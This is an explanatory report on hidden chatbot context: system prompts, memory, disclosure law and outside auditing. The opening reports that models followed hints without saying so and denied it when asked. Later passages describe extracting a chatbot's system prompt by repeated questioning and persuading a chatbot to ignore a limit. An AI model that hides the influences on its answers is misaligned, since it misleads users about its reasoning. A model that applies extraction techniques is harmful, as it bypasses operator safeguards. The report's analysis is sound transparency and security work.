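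Noticing a clue is also different from being influenced by it. Mehta reports 382 answers that followed a clue without mentioning it, and records a denial in 317 of these when the model was asked. That seems to contradict the 99.4 percent figure, unless those models admitted seeing the clue but denied that it had affected them. Mehta does not explain the discrepancy.

Telling a model in advance to look for hints does not solve the problem. With that instruction, models reported hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none. They also followed misleading hints more often (53.2 percent of the time, up from 29.5 percent without it), perhaps because the instruction drew attention to them.

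A user who asks an open question may still get a useful lead. If the chatbot says it warned her because she has a baby, she can delete that note from its memory and ask about the heater again. If it cites only the heater's thermostat and safety switch, she has learned little, because it might say the same thing with or without a retailer's instruction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can vary between runs, so she may get two different ones if she asks twice. She can't remove the retailer's system prompt to see what changes, but she can put the same question to a chatbot that doesn't belong to a heater retailer.

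## Publishing system prompts and other ways to disclose hidden context

If a shop published its chatbot's instructions, customers would not need to ask the chatbot about them. Few companies do anything like this. Among the large developers, only Anthropic seems to keep an up-to-date public record of its chatbot's system prompts, and that record leaves out much of what the model receives.

### What Anthropic publishes

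Since August 2024, Anthropic has posted system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, adding dated entries when it changes them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, calls Anthropic's transparency about its prompts and behaviour rules "industry-leading".

The dated entries let outsiders see how the instructions change from one model to the next. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a long passage telling Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, with an exception for lyrics and poems published before 1929. Days earlier, news had broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence. Anthropic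 had also dropped rules that told Claude not to thank people for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. A user could hardly have noticed either change from a single answer.

Willison also found a case where the published text explains an odd answer. The new prompt includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample reply in which Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude offered him the axolotl in almost the same words. Without the published prompt, he might not have known that the axolotl came from the prompt.

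### What stays unpublished

A published system prompt may differ from the one the model used for a given answer. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* page stated that, for current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which Claude uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Someone who looks up the prompt to understand an answer based on a web search therefore reads a different version from the one the model received.

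Anthropic also leaves most tool instructions out of the prompts it publishes. Willison noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet Claude could describe detailed rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, Claude replied that the core prompt is followed by further blocks of text on memory, past chats, web search and file creation. This account fits the leaked Claude prompts, which are several times longer than the published ones, though a model can be wrong about its own context. Anthropic also publishes no prompts for its Claude Code and Cowork products.

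OpenAI relies mainly on its public rulebook, the *Model Spec*. In a 2025 edition, since replaced, the company promised "further transparency" when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in its own products, for example through system messages. The rulebook describes how models should behave in general, but it doesn't contain the specific instructions in use on a given day, such as the default level of detail that users found in GPT-5.

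In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a study mode for ChatGPT and said it ran on custom instructions written with teachers and other education experts. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, extracted what appeared to be those instructions by asking the chatbot in several ways and getting the same text each time. He found that OpenAI mostly did not try to prevent this. This helps people who know how to extract a prompt, but it does not replace publication, because outsiders cannot confirm that the extracted text is complete.

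According to the Future of Life Institute, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish system prompts for their leading models as of November 2025. xAI did, but it appears to have stopped updating them around that time.

The largest gap in disclosure is the text that operators write. Even if every developer published its own prompts in full, customers still could not read what an airline, a bank or a heater shop had added. The instruction to favour sponsored flights in the booking experiments was an example of operator text. WhatsApp's notes about regulators became public only because of a bug.

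### What 109 users wanted

*Who Controls the Conversation?* includes a survey of what users want to know about system prompts. Neumann and colleagues showed 109 people examples from Anthropic's and xAI's prompts, then asked whether, when and in what form they wanted to see such text. The paper's figure of 89 percent wanting transparency combines the 67.9 percent who definitely wanted some with the 21.1 percent who said it depended on the situation. Several people in the second group wanted it for medical, legal or financial advice but not for routine questions.

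Participants disagreed about what form disclosure should take. Across different moments of use, they chose the full prompt 27 percent of the time and a summary 23 percent of the time. A table in the paper presents these figures as shares of participants, but they are shares of all choices. For a settings page, 47 percent of choices were for the full prompt. For the start of a new chat, a summary was the most popular option, with 39 percent.

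Most participants also accepted some general arguments against publication, with 73 percent choosing security risks as a valid argument and 57 percent choosing misuse. They were least concerned about protecting companies from brand damage or legal liability. These answers are consistent with wanting disclosure, because people can accept that a risk exists without thinking that it outweighs the benefits.

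The sample was small and unusual. Even if the 109 people had been a random sample of users, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 94 percent, rather than 89. All of them spoke English, 44 percent used AI at least daily, and only 12 percent had been completely unaware that system prompts existed. People who rarely use chatbots might care less, or be more alarmed to learn about the instructions.

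The survey also recorded only what people said they wanted, and asking for transparency takes less effort than reading a system prompt. Most ChatGPT users don't open the links in its answers, so few might read a published prompt. Publishing prompts could still be useful if journalists and researchers read them for everyone else, as Willison does with Anthropic's.

### The case for keeping prompts confidential

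The most serious reason companies give for keeping system prompts secret is the risk of misuse. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the chatbot to approve refunds under £20 without a receipt. If the shop published that line, people could claim refunds for things they never bought. Publishing a list of forbidden phrases would likewise help people word harmful requests to avoid those phrases.

OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not rely on it for security. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by sending messages and watching the replies, even if they never see the exact wording. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The bank should enforce the limit in its payment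 software, so that persuading the chatbot to ignore it has no effect. Publishing the prompt would then reveal the limit without letting anyone exceed it.

OWASP kept this position and widened it in its 2026 list, which was published in August and draws on thousands of security incidents (OWASP, 2026). The category once called system prompt leakage is now "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it covers any text in the context that is not meant for users but that an attacker could get the model to reveal. That includes developers' instructions, tool descriptions and policy text, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this text, keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never rely on it as the only safeguard.

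A company can follow this advice on designing secure software and still keep its prompts private, since publishing them would save an attacker some work. But the advice weakens the argument that publication would be dangerous. If revealing the prompt would let people steal from the shop, the shop already has a security problem, and secrecy can only delay the theft. The argument still partly holds for instructions that software outside the model can't easily replace, such as how to recognise someone who is disguising a harmful request.

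The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on who wrote the prompt. A small company may have spent months refining instructions that a rival could copy in seconds. The argument is weaker for the best-known chatbots, because hundreds of supposedly leaked prompts are already online. It is also a better reason to keep a prompt's wording secret than to hide the policy behind it. An airline website could tell customers that its chatbot favours three paying partners without revealing how it phrased the instruction.

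A practical objection to publishing full prompts is that they would overload readers. The leaked Claude prompts averaged about 20,000 words, which would take most people well over an hour to read. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short guide to the main priorities, with the full text available in the settings. But the company would choose what the guide includes. WhatsApp could have summarised its notes as "The assistant refers legal questions to qualified professionals", which would be true but omit the instruction not to recommend a regulator.

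### The case for disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is that some instructions work against the person reading the answer, who has no other reliable way to find out. Participants in the book-buying experiment mostly failed to identify which books the chatbot was promoting. A reader who asks the model about its instructions may get only a refusal.

Disclosure would also help people tell whether a misleading answer came from the model or from an operator's instruction. Researchers and journalists need dated versions of system prompts to explain why a chatbot's answers changed. Neumann and colleagues used the archive of Claude's prompts to show that Anthropic had moved within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content.

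These arguments apply to some lines of a prompt more than others. Readers lose more when a company hides an instruction to promote a product, withhold an option or present one side of a dispute than when it hides its formatting rules, which harms few of them. A short, specific notice of such instructions would satisfy much of the case for disclosure while avoiding most of the security risk and extra reading. The notice would still depend on the company's honesty, so someone independent would need access to the full prompt to check it.

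Even a published prompt can mislead, as xAI's incomplete files did in July 2025, and models don't always follow their instructions. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating the text of prompts could therefore create a "false sense of control".

### What the law covers

That paper examines two policies that explicitly mention system prompts, one American and one European. The American one is Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier can disclose the system prompt to show that it is open about any ideological judgements in its model, or it can provide specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

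The White House budget office followed with purchasing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must obtain basic material such as an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model and guidance for users. They can also request fuller information, including system prompts. The supplier gives all of this to the agency and has no duty to publish it. The guidance covers the product as a whole, so it doesn't require a record of the memories or retrieved pages behind a particular answer.

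In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty requires disclosure of the context given to the model, so WhatsApp's chatbot could meet the first duty by announcing that it was an AI and still follow a hidden note about regulators.

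The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that applies only to the most advanced models. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign this chapter must describe how they intend a model to behave, including by "providing the system prompt". They report this to the EU's AI Office, not to users. The measure does not list memory or retrieved text, and it does not cover the prompt that a shop writes for its own chatbot.

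Data protection law covers memory better. Under the GDPR, a person in the EU can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, which would include a stored note about her baby. The copy would not show which answers the note had influenced.

Consumer law may apply to the effects of system prompts, even though it doesn't mention them. US law prohibits misleading omissions that matter to a buyer's decision. EU law requires companies that return search results to disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking. A company whose flight chatbot secretly favours sponsors could plausibly break either rule, though a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result.

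In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how the companies develop the chatbots' characters, process what users type and use personal information from conversations. These questions relate to the chatbots' instructions and memory. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

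| Rule | Instructions | Memory | Retrieved text | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing rules | System prompt is one possible disclosure | No specific duty | No specific duty | The agency buying the product |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No | Users learn only that AI is involved |
| EU code, Measure 7.1 | Developer's system prompt | Not listed | Not listed | The EU's AI Office |
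| GDPR right of access | Only personal data in them | Yes | Only personal data about the person asking | The person who asks |
| US and EU consumer law | If hiding them misleads buyers | If hiding it misleads buyers | If hiding it misleads buyers | Depends on the case |

### Testing a chatbot from outside

Outsiders can also look for hidden instructions without permission by testing how a chatbot behaves. An auditor asks the same set of questions many times each week and checks whether the answers have shifted more than chance would explain.

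Suppose an auditor asks a company's support chatbot 40 questions, 50 times each, every week. One question is how to complain about the company. In the first week 30 of the 50 answers mention a regulator, and in the second week only 12 do. A common test divides the change by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

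Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two weekly rates, 0.60 and 0.24, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers, and *p* is the rate for both weeks combined, 0.42. The result is about 3.6. If nothing had changed, a shift at least that large in either direction would occur less than 0.1 percent of the time.

The auditor tests 40 questions each week, so at the usual threshold of 5 percent, about two would produce false alarms even if the chatbot never changed. The auditor has to allow for this, and a simple way is to divide the threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.125 percent. The shift in answers about regulators is significant even at this stricter threshold.

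Smaller shifts are hard to detect. If mentions of a regulator had fallen only from 30 to 24, the change could easily have been due to chance. The auditor would need about 560 answers to that question each week to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 48 percent at the stricter threshold. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If none of 50 answers contains a certain kind of promotion, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent.

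A clear shift isn't enough to identify its cause. The company might have changed its system prompt, the model, the search software or the help pages, or sent the question to a different model. According to one of Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Opus 5, the user may have selected a version of Claude Fable, but a safeguard redirected the question. An auditor who recorded only the selected model could mistake the redirection for a change in Fable's behaviour.

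Auditors can narrow down the cause by comparing the support chatbot with the same model reached directly through the developer's programming interface. If only the chatbot stops mentioning regulators, the cause is probably something the operator added, not a change to the model. If the prompts are dated, auditors can also check whether a new instruction appeared just before the shift. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies record what they changed in a prompt, when, why and who approved it.

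Repeated testing won't show a shift in answers if the instruction was there from the start. If WhatsApp's note had been in use before the first week of an audit, the chatbot might have left out regulators every week. Comparing it with other companies' chatbots could raise suspicion, but those chatbots might have different instructions or give shorter answers.

Personal context is even harder to test from outside. An auditor normally uses new accounts, which have no memories, so the results may not apply to somebody with two years of stored conversations. The auditor can create invented histories on test accounts and compare the answers, but each history takes time and represents only one imaginary user. The auditor will also miss an instruction that takes effect only when someone mentions a lawyer, unless one of the test questions does so.

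### What to record with an answer

Medical researchers have developed checklists for reporting tests of language models, and many of the items would be useful in other fields. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for health care. Its 19 main items include the exact version of the model, the prompts and the settings that control how the software picks tokens.

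CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, appeared in several medical journals later in 2025. It has 12 main items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers should state whether they used a website or a programming interface, when and where they asked each question, and whether they started a new chat each time. They should also supply the chatbot's full answers. Starting a new chat doesn't clear the chatbot's memory, however. Both checklists are older than ChatGPT's current memory system, so testers should also record the memory settings.

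The table applies these ideas to the heater question. It adds details about memory and retrieved pages that someone would need to repeat the test.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and how the tester reached it | Shop's website, in a browser, without an account |
| Model | Not stated by the shop |
| Date, time, place and language | 3 December 2026, 2:10 p.m., Leeds, English |
| System prompt | Unknown, and the chatbot declined to discuss it |
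| Memory and custom instructions | None visible, because the tester had no account |
| Earlier turns | None, with a new chat for each run |
| Exact question | "Can I leave this on overnight?", asked on the page for the heater |
| Search and retrieved pages | Two links, with a saved copy of each page |
| Number of runs | 20, of which 11 warned against overnight use |
| Answers | All 20 in full, without edits |

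An entry such as "unknown" is worth including, because readers then know of an influence that the tester could not rule out. If the tester used Claude's website, the record could include the published prompt and its date, with a note that the version in use may have differed. Anyone who reports a single answer should say so, and say whether they picked it from several.

Someone who receives a model's answer from another person can ask for the exact question, the date and the product, and ask whether memory was on. Before acting on important advice, they should read the pages the answer relied on and save copies as well as links, because pages can change, as WhatsApp's help pages did.
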